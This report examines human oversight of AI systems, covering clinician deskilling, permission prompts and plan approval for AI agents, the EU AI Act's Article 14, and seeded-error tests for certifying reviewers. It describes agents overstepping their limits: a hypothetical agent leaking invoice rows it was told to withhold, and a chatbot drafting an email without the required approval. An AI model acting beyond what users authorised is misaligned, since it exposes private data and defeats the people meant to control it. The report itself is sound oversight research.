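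The other study, by Okumura and colleagues, covered more than 4,700 matched examinations over three years at one centre. According to *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial in *Endoscopy*, unaided detection did not decline. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved, while weaker ones did not. The research team included developers of the software, and Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors may improve over three years for other reasons.

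The results may also differ because the Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI when the researchers tested them, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once doctors stop using AI. That would do little to help the bank, whose reviewers use the software every day and would have to take over as soon as it failed. None of the three studies measured whether doctors got worse at noticing the AI's mistakes, so they offer only indirect evidence on oversight.

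### Practising without the system

In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that losing some skills to automation isn't harmful in itself, because doctors may redirect their attention to other parts of the examination. They consider it unsafe when an institution fails to preserve the skills people need if the automation is missing or misleading. They recommend scheduling periods with the AI switched off, in routine work or simulation, and separately auditing performance with and without it. In the same exchange of letters, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov recommend sessions without AI for trainees, who might otherwise never learn to search the bowel systematically.

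None of these studies tested whether scheduled practice preserves skill, and the Polish figures give some reason to doubt that it does. After the AI was introduced, doctors still did 47% of their examinations without it, yet their detection rate in those examinations fell. If the decline was real, working unaided about half the time did not prevent it. Doctors may also need feedback on their practice, since one who overlooks an adenoma usually doesn't find out that day.

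The bank can give reviewers feedback without putting customers at risk by testing them on old files on which several careful loan officers had agreed. It could hide the recommendation and show reviewers the agreed answer after they decide. If each of the 12 reviewers spent half a day a month on 15 files, the tests would take six working days a month, about a third of a full-time post. Fifteen files would show little about one reviewer, but the team's 2,160 files a year could reveal a general decline.

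New reviewers should work without recommendations until they meet the bank's standard, because practice sessions can't preserve a skill that reviewers haven't yet learned. If the bank also has all reviewers record their own judgement before seeing the recommendation, they will practise on every file and will mainly use the monthly sessions to learn which kinds of case they get wrong.

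## Approving the actions of AI agents

The bank's reviewers decide one loan at a time, and each file contains most of what they need. An AI agent instead pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as email, payment systems and program code, and each step can affect the next. If the retailer asks an agent to restock its shops, the agent may take 300 steps to compare prices, write to suppliers and place orders. If a rule only says that a person must approve "each decision", the designer can't tell whether to ask for 300 approvals, one for each order or one for the whole task.

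### What a permission prompt leaves out

The usual safeguard is a permission prompt, which pauses the agent until the user allows or refuses its next action. Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, originally asked before changing any file or running any command, according to the company's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Users therefore couldn't start a long task and leave.

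Many approval prompts show a command but not its effect. A request to run a setup script looks routine, yet approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) traces 105 of 290 reported incidents partly to failures in user review. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt gave them too little information.

An approval prompt can describe an action accurately and still not show that the action completes a harmful sequence. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to check supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a report, then asks to send the report to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient, the agent is allowed to send email and the file name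 looks normal, so nothing in the prompt reveals that the report contains the rows the user wanted to keep private.

Hossain and colleagues tested four versions of the prompt on 80 volunteers, with 20 people per version. Each person judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What reviewers saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
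| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence spelled out | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. Spelling out the consequence may have helped further, but the difference from the plain log could be due to chance. Where the violation depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 requests whether they saw the plain log or the version that spelled out the consequence.

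The best prompt quoted the user's restriction, showed the exact action, stated its combined effect and linked each claim to the evidence. Producing such a prompt requires separate software that records which files came from which data, because the agent's own account may be wrong. In a separate test, this software flagged 107 of 120 violations, and a reviewer who trusted it completely would have missed most of the other 13. Better prompts also take longer to read. At 33 seconds each, 300 of them would take two and three-quarter hours, so a designer who wants careful approval has to ask for it less often.

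### How often people approve, interrupt and stop being asked

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This doesn't prove that they are careless, because a perfectly careful user would approve 99.9% of requests if one in a thousand were dangerous.

An experiment in the same report is better evidence. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers refused only six commands that the check would have allowed, so requiring both to approve would have blocked 943.

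The testers weren't working on their own projects, and a developer with files to lose might take more care. The experiment also counted only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how many harmless ones the automated check would block. Anthropic has a commercial interest in agents that run for longer without interruption. Willison (2026), an independent developer, comments on the report in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. He accepts that constant confirmation doesn't keep people safe, but he points to the 11% of dangerous commands that the check missed and wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims.

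Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. These percentages cover only sessions that a safety system had flagged, so they don't measure the risk of an ordinary session. Users also chose their own mode, so the results don't prove that the check caused the difference.

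Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

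Anthropic suggests that experienced users switch from approving actions to monitoring them. This is plausible, but users most often interrupted to supply missing information or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow or doing too much (17%). A user who interrupted was paying attention, but might not have noticed a dangerous action. People who distrusted the agent may also have stopped using it long before their 750th session.

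By August 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission prompts bypassed. That month, Anthropic made the automated check the default for new sessions on several plans, so the figures on experience come from when approval prompts were the default.

Surveys suggest that users overestimate how careful they are. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% approved by default, and 33.6% had become less careful over time. These figures come mainly from people who write software, where tests can reveal many mistakes and earlier versions are often easy to restore, so they are weak evidence about someone whose agent sends payments.

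### Choosing what to approve

If AESIA's advice on validating each action were applied to every step an agent takes, it would produce the stream of prompts that the testers stopped reading. In its February report, Anthropic argues that a legal duty to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic's experiment supports this for routine commands, but the argument is much weaker for a step that affects someone directly, such as sending a rejection letter.

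A designer can instead reserve approval for actions that are costly or hard to undo. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a filter that blocks dangerous actions, allows low-risk ones and sends everything else to a person. This could remove most approval prompts. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million actions by agents using its models, only 0.8% appeared irreversible, or about two or three in a task of 300 steps. A purchasing agent would probably take more irreversible actions, because almost half the sample came from software engineering. Anthropic also had its model Claude classify each action separately, so a step that completed a harmful sequence could have counted as harmless.

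Some companies that use the automated check already have a person decide on certain actions. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that an engineer at the payroll company Gusto verifies each action by hand when the agent works on live infrastructure. A manager at Garner Health doesn't let the check approve messages to other people. Anthropic published these cases to promote the product, but they still illustrate where satisfied customers want a person to decide.

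Approving a plan takes less time than approving each of its steps. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes systems that ask for one decision on a whole plan. It also describes Devin, a coding agent that adds a later check on the finished code. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual requests. They evidently engage more with plans, although many may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because it is unsafe.

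Plan approval wouldn't have prevented the invoice leak, because the plan to send totals was sound but the agent didn't follow it. Software therefore has to compare each later action with the plan and ask for approval again if they differ. Checkpoints during the task can also help. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) calculates when to ask by weighing the time each check takes against the time needed to redo work after an error. Of 48 participants, 39 preferred these checkpoints to a single check at the end, and tasks took 13.5% less time. The gain may be smaller with newer agents that make fewer mistakes. The calculation also minimises lost time, so it is a poor guide when an error could empty a bank account.

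The remaining option is to set limits in advance and review the results afterwards. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested advance limits with 113 people who didn't work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who were asked to approve each action blocked 60% of those seven, while people who had set rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information blocked 40%.

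The rules did little because people avoided deciding in advance. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each rule, and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140. When the extra actions came up for approval, they accepted two thirds of them. Some of these acceptances were reasonable, since a traveller may be glad that the assistant called the airport to confirm her flight. Yan assigned the last participants only to the group with rules, so the groups weren't fully random. Still, a company that relies on advance limits should check how many of its rules allow or forbid an action without asking the user.

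### Ten actions of a purchasing agent

Suppose the retailer lets its purchasing agent spend up to €200 per order and €1,000 a week with suppliers it has already approved. The agent's possible actions might then fall into these groups.

| Action | Can the retailer undo it? | Cost of a mistake | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare prices on public websites | Nothing to undo | Almost none | Allow |
| Draft an order without sending it | Yes | Almost none | Allow |
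| Ask an approved supplier for a quotation | No, but it commits the retailer to nothing | Low | Allow, using a fixed template |
| Order €80 of paper bags with a right of return | Yes | Low | Allow within the weekly limit |
| Order €150 of signs printed with the shop's name | No | Low | Allow within the weekly limit |
| Order €6,000 of shelving with 48 hours to cancel | Only for 48 hours | High | Require approval |
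| Pay a €2,000 invoice | Rarely | High | Require approval |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Yes, until the next payment | Very high | Require approval after a call to the supplier |
| Accept a two-year supply contract | Rarely | Very high | Require approval from someone who may sign contracts |
| Send a supplier the retailer's customer list | No | High, mostly for the customers | Never allow |

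The printed signs can't be returned, but the retailer can afford to lose €150, so they don't need approval. The shelving order needs approval because it becomes final if nobody looks at it for two days, even though the retailer could cancel it before then.

Sorting actions individually doesn't account for their combined effect. Thirty orders of €200 cost as much as the shelving, so the payment system has to enforce the weekly limit as well as the limit per order. Similarly, if the agent asks to pay an invoice three days after the supplier's bank details changed, the approval prompt should mention the change, because the retailer loses money only when it pays into a false account. The retailer should also review the small orders each month and lower the limits if it finds waste.

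### Whether Article 14 fits agents

Buying stock is not a use listed in Annex III of the AI Act, so Article 14 would not normally apply to this agent. The article would apply if the retailer had an agent sift job applications.

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that Article 14(4) relies on a control framework that is hard to establish for agents. An overseer has to understand the system's behaviour in time to act, but agents can work faster than people can follow and may interact with one another. Article 14(4) also assumes that someone can stop the system safely and reverse what it did. Automatic shutdown works only if the designers foresaw the event that should trigger it, and restoring an earlier state is impossible if the agent has done something irreversible.

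Gardhouse and colleagues see a gap in responsibility too. The company that builds the agent must design it for oversight, but may lack the information it needs about the underlying model to do this well. They also doubt that the deployer's general duty to follow instructions clearly extends to setting up complex oversight.

The objection about shutdown is weaker than it looks, because a person with a stop button doesn't need a list of triggers to use it. But she has to notice that something is wrong, and by then the agent may have rejected fifty applicants. Requiring approval before any rejection goes out would solve much of this problem, since she could stop the agent while its work could still be undone.

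Baum and Laux think that limits set in advance may remain workable for agents that are too fast or opaque for people to supervise directly. They count such limits as supervision if people can revise them. Legal oversight requires more than this. They define an overseer as someone who is systematically prepared to monitor the system and intervene, and who is in a position to reduce its risks substantially, so a manager who sets a limit once and never reads the logs doesn't qualify.

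This reply works best for limits that software can enforce, such as whom the agent may contact or how much it may spend. The overseer then only has to check that the limits hold and still make sense, rather than follow all 300 steps. It works less well for matters of judgement. The retailer can forbid the agent to send rejections, but no limit can guarantee that the agent assesses an unusual career fairly. Limits also don't replace the ability to intervene in or interrupt the system, which Article 14(4) lists separately, so a provider would need both.

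Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, surveyed 21 proposed permission systems and found only six that clearly let users change or revoke a permission later. They also tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. In Claude Cowork, they found no way within the app to withdraw access to a folder during a session. The Claude chatbot's "Needs approval" setting didn't always lead to a prompt, and the chatbot created an email draft without asking. An assessor should therefore change a limit while the agent is running and check whether the agent obeys it, instead of relying on the settings page.

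### Frameworks and certificates for agents

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework advises organisations to define significant checkpoints at which an agent needs a person's approval, particularly before high-stakes or irreversible actions. This is close to the rule for the purchasing agent, but each organisation still has to decide which actions need approval.

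Gardhouse and colleagues find that existing standards in Europe don't yet adequately reflect what is distinctive about agents. A certifier could start from the autonomy certificate that Feng and colleagues propose, which is tied to specific tools. To cover human approval, the certificate would also have to list which actions need a person's approval, what that person sees, and who may change the list. If a retailer later connected a certified purchasing agent to its customer database, the certificate would no longer apply until someone had decided which of the new actions needed approval.

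## Testing and assessing oversight for a certificate

An assessor needs evidence that human reviewers influence results, and documents rarely provide it. A bank can have a written oversight policy, trained reviewers and a working override button while its reviewers confirm every recommendation without reading it. In *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, cites EU guidance that an organisation can't avoid the GDPR's rules on automated decisions by fabricating human involvement.

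### What a checklist can establish

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes methods ranging from simple checklists to experiments with overseers. Its sample checklist items include whether the system has a stop button, whether the overseer has received adequate training, and whether she has been made aware of the tendency to trust AI too much.

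A checklist takes little effort to apply, and one missing item can be enough to show that oversight is inadequate. If a system has no stop function, for example, an assessor doesn't need an experiment to show that overseers can't stop it. A complete checklist is much weaker evidence that oversight works, because a reviewer can count as "made aware" of automation bias after seeing a single slide about it.

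A longer list of requirements doesn't solve this problem. Langer and colleagues point out that one could keep adding requirements indefinitely, such as specific skills for overseers or a maximum shift length. In *AI Assessment in Practice*, Forster, Schilling and colleagues present a Swiss certification scheme with 62 objectives for human oversight, more than for any other topic. But the scheme has only 65 ways of showing that a system meets them, compared with 105 for its 36 reliability objectives. Forster and colleagues acknowledge that human oversight lacks established technical methods and metrics.

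*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) lists 66 ways to verify compliance and divides them into controls, which concern processes and documents, and tests, which measure how a system behaves. Five of the seven methods for technical robustness are tests, including simulated attacks, whereas all seven for human oversight are controls. In the paper's case study, the vehicle manufacturer Scania is developing AI that detects cyberattacks on a vehicle's internal network. The entry for manual override records that engineers can overrule the AI's decisions during development, but doesn't show how often they would notice a wrong one.

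The EDPS checklist (2026), the source of many of the working conditions in the section on preparing overseers, is more demanding. It builds on the EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), which analyses common misconceptions about oversight. The EDPS wants more formal, robust and fail-safe oversight where a high risk to people's rights is likely, and accepts lighter arrangements elsewhere. DLA Piper praises the checklist for turning legal concepts into a process that organisations can carry out, document and improve. However, institutions fill it in themselves, so a "yes" on workload limits may reflect their policy more closely than their actual practice.

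Questions can also reveal what a provider doesn't know. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank's developers and compliance staff to turn Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act into guiding questions for recruitment software. They found that a provider building on another company's language model may lack the technical information to answer some of these questions. An assessor should record such a gap as a finding, because a recruiter can hardly learn the software's limits if the provider doesn't know them.

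For most claims about oversight, an assessor can compare the document with something she observes herself.

| What the bank claims | What a document can show | What the assessor can do |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers know the software's weak points | They completed a course | Give them files that contain those weak points |
| Reviewers read the files | A limit of 30 files a day | Check in the log which documents they opened before deciding |
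| Managers accept overrides | A policy against penalising them | Trace the last 50 overrides and count how many a manager undid |
| The bank can work without the software | A continuity plan | Watch a rehearsal and count the files that reviewers decide |

### What an experiment adds and what it costs

Langer and colleagues propose experiments in which overseers monitor a system for a set time while researchers measure whether the overseers detect problematic outputs, intervene when necessary and override accurately. Researchers could also compare screen layouts or ways of explaining an output and keep the one that works best.

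Planning such experiments and interpreting their results requires training in psychology or human-computer interaction. Reliable conclusions often need several studies, and the results may not transfer to another workplace. Nobody has settled how often to repeat a test after a software update or a change of staff. Small businesses without a compliance department would find such testing particularly hard, though Langer and colleagues worry that unclear standards already discourage these businesses from using AI.

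They suggest combining the two methods, for example by running an experiment when a checklist gives no clear result. This is too lenient for a high-risk system, because a bank with perfect paperwork and careless reviewers would clearly pass the checklist and skip the experiment. It is safer to use the checklist to reject unsuitable systems quickly, then test every remaining system whose certificate will claim that people catch its errors.

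Experiments also make it harder to justify an oversight arrangement in hindsight. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and a company can always describe what it did as the best possible option. The bank can't make that argument if it and the assessor agree on a pass mark before the experiment.

Fairness is harder to test because it has several definitions that no system can satisfy together. An assessor can still test whether reviewers are consistent, for example by giving different reviewers pairs of files that differ only in the applicant's gender. If the decisions differ systematically, the assessor knows there is a problem without having to know which decision was right. But this test would miss a rule that treats both versions of a file equally and still harms women, such as a penalty for career breaks.

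### Handover, error detection and joint performance

An assessor also has to know what kind of success to test for. Gaube and colleagues call oversight effective if it makes harm less likely and less severe, and they describe three increasingly demanding ways to achieve this.

In a handover, people take over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. To test this at the bank, an assessor could switch off the recommendations in a copy of the system without warning, then measure how long reviewers take to find the undecided files and start deciding them correctly.

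Error detection requires people to notice wrong outputs while the system appears to be working normally, and to decide whether to override them. A team that handles a breakdown well may be poor at this, because a breakdown is obvious.

The most demanding grade is synergy, in which people and AI together perform better than either alone. To test for it, an assessor needs the results of the software alone, the reviewers alone and the two together on comparable files. Suppose the software makes 60 errors in 1,200 cases and unaided reviewers make 80. If the two together make 70, the software has helped the reviewers, but the bank would have had fewer errors with the software alone.

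A certificate should name the grade the assessor tested, since a buyer might read "effective human oversight" as a promise of synergy. For the bank, a reasonable minimum is that the handover succeeds and the reviewers detect errors at a good rate without doing more harm than they prevent.

### Running a seeded-error test

A seeded error is a wrong output that a tester inserts on purpose. Suppose an assessor uses seeded errors to measure how many wrong recommendations the bank's 12 reviewers catch. Before the test, she writes down the pass marks, the scoring rules and the conditions for repeating it.

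She then assembles 1,200 old applications, with 1,000 refusals and 200 approvals. This matches the ratio in the reviewers' normal work, where they decide 300 refusals and reread 60 approvals a day. Freelancers and other applicants with unusual records should appear as often as they do in the reviewers' real work. Two careful loan officers who haven't seen the software's recommendations decide the right answer for each file.

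In 60 files, or 5%, the assessor changes the recommendation to a wrong one. These errors should copy mistakes the software has actually made, including the explanations that came with them. AESIA's two examples of forced errors are an insulin dose based on abnormal blood values and an amount of aid out of line with a family's income. A competent professional might notice either at once, so a test made up of such errors would probably overstate how many ordinary errors she catches.

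The test is long because it uses a realistic error rate. A test in which half the recommendations were wrong would need only 120 files to include 60 errors, but reviewers would soon learn to distrust the software, and people find more errors when errors are common.

The reviewers may know they are taking part in a test, but not which recommendations are wrong or how many. The staff running the sessions shouldn't know either, because they might give hints without meaning to.

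Each reviewer works through 100 files at the usual limit of 30 a day, which takes about three and a half days. She uses her normal screen and gets the usual interruptions. Testing her on ten files in a quiet room would show how well she reviews at her best, but not how well she reviews a customer's file late on a Friday.

The system logs what each reviewer saw, which documents she opened, what she decided and when. The assessor counts a hit only if the reviewer rejects an incorrect output and also reaches the right decision. If she can only approve or refuse, rejecting the incorrect output is the right decision. But a doctor who notices that eight units of insulin are too many may still enter the wrong dose.

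If the budget allows, a second group should decide the same files without any recommendation, so that the assessor can separate over-reliance from ordinary mistakes, as in the trial with Spanish family doctors. This group's results also provide the human-only baseline required to test for synergy.

Afterwards, the assessor asks reviewers about the errors they missed. Gaube and colleagues list three conditions for successful monitoring: the relevant information must be available, overseers must notice it, and they must interpret it correctly. Training might help a reviewer who misread seasonal income on a bank statement, but it won't help one who was never shown the statement.

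At 12 minutes a file, the reviewers together spend 40 working days on the test, and having two loan officers judge every file would take another 80. The bank could save most of those 80 days by having the officers judge only the seeded files and any others in which a reviewer overrode the software. However, no one would then discover the errors that both the software and the reviewer made in the remaining files.

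### Test environments and live work

AESIA wants the forced-error mode to work only in test environments, because a planted error in live operation could lead to a real error. The deployer should use the mode before launch and again in training, in an environment with the same kinds of data and cases as in real work.

Airport security tests screeners while they work, using software that inserts fictional threats, such as the image of a gun, into X-ray pictures of real luggage. Once a screener has reacted or let the bag pass, the software displays a message that the threat was fictional. She can't know in advance whether a threat is real, so the test measures her ordinary attention. Missing a fictional threat harms nobody because the object isn't in the bag.

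A wrong recommendation in a real customer's file is more dangerous, because if the reviewer misses it, the customer may lose a loan she should have had. The bank could come closer to the airport method by adding fictional applicants to the live queue and preventing the software from sending them letters or money. AESIA's advice would still rule this out, and its caution is reasonable, since if that safeguard failed once, the bank could pay out a loan to a person who doesn't exist.

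A test environment is good enough for a certificate issued before launch. But reviewers who know they are being tested are likely to be more careful than usual, so the assessor should treat the result as the best performance the bank can expect in daily work.

### When review adds more errors than it removes

The assessor also has to count the correct outputs that reviewers wrongly change. Let *N* be the number of cases, *p* the share of wrong outputs, *h* the hit rate and *f* the false override rate. After review, the number of wrong decisions is

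*N* × [*p* × (1 − *h*) + (1 − *p*) × *f*].

The first part is the number of errors that reviewers miss, and the second is the number they create. Without review there would be *N* × *p* errors, so review reduces errors only if *h* × *p* is greater than *f* × (1 − *p*). This is the condition that the bank applied earlier to its refusals.

Suppose reviewers read all 1,200 applications, 5% of the recommendations are wrong, and the reviewers have a hit rate of 50% and a false override rate of 3%. They correct 30 of the 60 wrong recommendations but also change about 34 of the 1,140 correct ones, so the bank ends up with about 64 errors instead of 60. At that hit rate, review reduces errors only if the false override rate is below about 2.6%.

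The calculation changes if some errors are worse than others. If an uncorrected wrong output does harm *C*₁ and a wrongly changed correct output does harm *C*₂, review reduces total harm when

*h* × *p* × *C*₁ > *f* × (1 − *p*) × *C*₂.

In the example, this is true once *C*₁ is about 1.14 times *C*₂. If an uncorrected error is twice as harmful, total harm falls from 120 units to about 94, even though the number of errors rises.

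The bank could choose weights that justify almost any result, so it should agree on them with the assessor before the test. Its accounts record what it loses on a bad loan but not what a customer loses through a wrongful refusal, and a certificate that concerns people's rights has to take both into account. The assessor should also calculate results for refusals and approvals separately, because a reviewer who overturns a correct approval denies someone a loan, while one who overturns a correct refusal may leave someone with a debt they can't repay.

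Two teams can differ in how well they tell wrong outputs from correct ones, or merely in how readily they override. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which overseers gather clues until they have enough evidence to intervene. Signal detection theory measures the ability to tell the two kinds of output apart as

*d*′ = *z*(*h*) − *z*(*f*),

where *z* converts a percentage into a position on the standard normal curve. For the reviewers above, *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(3%) is −1.88, so *d*′ is 1.88. Now imagine a second team that catches 80% of the wrong recommendations but overrides 15% of the correct ones. Its *d*′ is also 1.88, so it is no better at recognising errors and simply overrides more often. It would miss 12 errors and create 171, leaving the bank with almost three times as many as the first team. A pass mark that covered only the hit rate would favour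 the second team.

The theory also shows how much the bank could gain by telling reviewers to override less. If all errors are equally bad, reviewers with a *d*′ of 1.88 do best by overriding only when they are very sure. They would catch about 27% of the wrong recommendations and change 0.6% of the correct ones, cutting total errors from 60 to 51. This assumes that the evidence in both kinds of file follows normal curves of equal width, which is at best roughly true. To get far below 51, the bank has to help reviewers recognise errors, for example by showing them better evidence.

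### How much sixty seeded errors can prove

Suppose the reviewers catch 54 of the 60 seeded errors. That is a hit rate of 90%, but they might have done worse with 60 other errors. To allow for luck, the assessor calculates the hit rate at which a team would catch 54 or more only 5% of the time. This rate, called the one-sided 95% lower bound, is about 81%. The test therefore supports the claim that reviewers catch at least 81% of such errors under these conditions, not 90%.

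If the pass mark is a lower bound of 80%, a team needs at least 54 hits to pass. A good team with a true hit rate of 90% would still fail about four times in ten. The bank can reduce this risk by paying for a larger test. It shouldn't be allowed to repeat the same test until it passes, because a weak team would eventually pass by chance. The rules should set the number of attempts in advance and require new files for each one.

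The same reasoning applies to false overrides. If the reviewers change 34 of the 1,140 correct recommendations, the upper bound on the false override rate is about 4%. With a hit rate of 81% and a false override rate of 4%, the unfavourable ends of both ranges, they would correct about 49 errors and create about 46, so review would help only slightly.

These bounds assume that every seeded error is an independent trial. In fact each reviewer judged five of them, and someone who misses one may tend to miss others too. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of trials by

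1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*,

where *m* is the number of seeded errors per reviewer and *ρ* is the correlation between results from the same reviewer. If *ρ* is 0.2, the 60 errors carry only as much information as 33 independent ones, and the lower bound falls to about 77%. If four reviewers had judged 15 errors each, the 60 would count as about 16 and the bound would be below 70%. An assessor who can afford only a fixed number of files should therefore spread them over as many reviewers as possible.

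Claims about particular groups need larger samples. If 20 of the seeded errors concern freelancers and the reviewers catch 18, the hit rate is again 90%, but the lower bound is only about 72%, even before any correction for reviewers.

### Human factors validation of medical devices

Makers of medical devices already test whether people can use a product safely. The main US reference is nonbinding guidance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices*. Under its 2016 edition, representative users test the final design in realistic conditions and perform every critical task, meaning one in which a mistake could cause serious harm. The FDA (2026) issued a new final edition in August to make devices as likely as possible to be safe and effective for their intended users, uses and surroundings.

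The main purpose of this kind of validation is to find the causes of mistakes. If one nurse in 15 misreads a decimal point on an infusion pump, the manufacturer has to check whether the display misled her, even though the other 14 read it correctly. An assessor of AI oversight should treat missed errors the same way, because six misses with a common cause may have a simple remedy.

The 2016 edition recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users. Fifteen participants are often enough to reveal serious design faults but too few to establish a hit rate. Even if all 15 succeed at a task, the lower bound on the success rate is only 82%. An AI provider could start with a study of this size and fix the faults it finds before paying for the large seeded-error test.

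The FDA also expects different evidence for different submissions, as FDA Law Blog's *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information* (2026) explains. Some submissions for modified devices need only a conclusion and a short summary. If a new device has no critical tasks, or a modification neither adds nor affects any, the manufacturer explains why. Other submissions include a full report with validation tests.

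A similar rule for AI oversight would help settle how often to repeat a test. The bank's provider could change the colour of a menu with a brief explanation, but it would have to run a new seeded-error test if it changed what reviewers see before they decide. The assessor would have to check those explanations, because a provider might describe moving the recommendation to the top of the screen as a cosmetic change.

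### Following the paper trail

Even a good test covers only a few days, so the assessor also needs documents that show how the oversight was set up and whether it continues. AESIA lists 32 documents on human oversight, some from the provider and some from the deployer. The first 24 are mainly requirements and manuals for other duties under the AI Act, such as risk management, data quality and cybersecurity. The last eight cover governance, forced errors, the level of autonomy and the means of stopping the system. For forced errors, AESIA lists only manuals that describe the function. A provider could therefore submit all 32 documents without including any test results, so the assessor should ask for those too.

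Gaube and colleagues offer a template that auditors can use to check for gaps. An organisation describes the task and the AI system, then the people, technology and rules that make up the oversight, and finally how overseers monitor, assess risks, decide and intervene. The team tried the template on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, writing down roles and decision thresholds showed that responsibility could get lost between two formally designated overseers.

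An assessor learns more by following one risk through all the documents than by reading each one separately to confirm that it exists. If the bank's risk analysis mentions that the software underrates freelancers with uneven earnings, she looks for this weakness in the manual, the training exercises, the seeded errors and the complaint records. If the training leaves it out, the bank knew about the problem and didn't tell the people who were supposed to catch it.

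The assessor can also work backwards from decisions. She picks 20 at random from the log and, for each one, checks whether the reviewer had completed training on the software version in use that day, what the reviewer saw on screen, how long the review took, and whether the customer's letter matches the decision. The assessor should choose the files herself, because the bank would naturally offer its best ones.

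Dates can show whether the bank justified a decision in hindsight, which Langer and colleagues warn about. If the bank wrote its justification for the level of autonomy a week before the assessment, it probably didn't use it to choose the level. The document's version history may show whether the team compared alternatives before or after the provider built the software. A log that reviewers and managers can't edit is stronger evidence than a policy, which anyone can write quickly.

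### A trial certification with the Fraunhofer catalogue

Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2025), in *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues*, tried out the Fraunhofer audit catalogue on EmoPy, existing open-source software that recognises emotions in faces, as used in an art installation called RIOT. A webcam records viewers as they stand watching a film, and the plot changes depending on whether they seem angry, afraid, calm or surprised.

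They gave autonomy and control a medium protection requirement because the film temporarily influences what viewers perceive. A medium rating should lead to a closer examination, but they examined only reliability and fairness to keep the work manageable. The trial therefore provides little evidence of how well the catalogue's questions on human control work in practice.

The shorter workshop paper, *AI Certification and Assessment Catalogues*, presents fairness and reliability as the two areas rated medium and refers readers to the longer paper for the full table. Someone who read only the shorter paper wouldn't learn that autonomy and control had the same rating. A certificate could mislead buyers in the same way, so it should list every area that the assessor rated but didn't examine.

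The system failed the assessment. Autischer and colleagues judged that its reliability could be certified with better documentation and robustness testing. They found that its fairness needed major improvements before it could be certified, because nobody had properly analysed possible biases or defined which groups to compare.

They found the catalogue thorough but slow to use, with some almost identical questions and little guidance on how to answer them. The overview of the system's life cycle was the most helpful starting point. They recommend collecting all the documentation in one archive before beginning.

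Their most important finding for human oversight is that the catalogue relies entirely on documentation and does not require direct examination of code. They consider this an advantage for providers that want to keep their code secret, but suggest adding technical checks from other catalogues. An inspector who relied on documents alone could accept a well-described stop function without testing it. For human oversight, the additional checks would have to include tests with people.

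The trial also lacked a development team, because EmoPy's developers had moved on years before. The lead developer answered questions, but some details were no longer available, so Autischer and colleagues had to assume which model the installation used and which emotions it was trained to recognise. In a normal certification, the provider would correct the faults and resubmit the system, but here the assessors could only pass or fail it as it stood.

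The bank would face the same problem if its reviewers failed a seeded-error test and its provider no longer had anyone who could change the screen. Before buying the software, the bank should therefore get a contract that commits the provider to correcting faults found in testing and supporting a repeat test.

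## How oversight fails in use and how monitoring shows it

Overseers have to keep catching errors for years after a certification test. Official inquiries, court files and journalists' investigations show how they can fail. In the four cases below, a driver stopped watching, doctors had too many claims to judge, job counsellors almost never used their power to disagree, and welfare officials no longer checked debts before sending them out.

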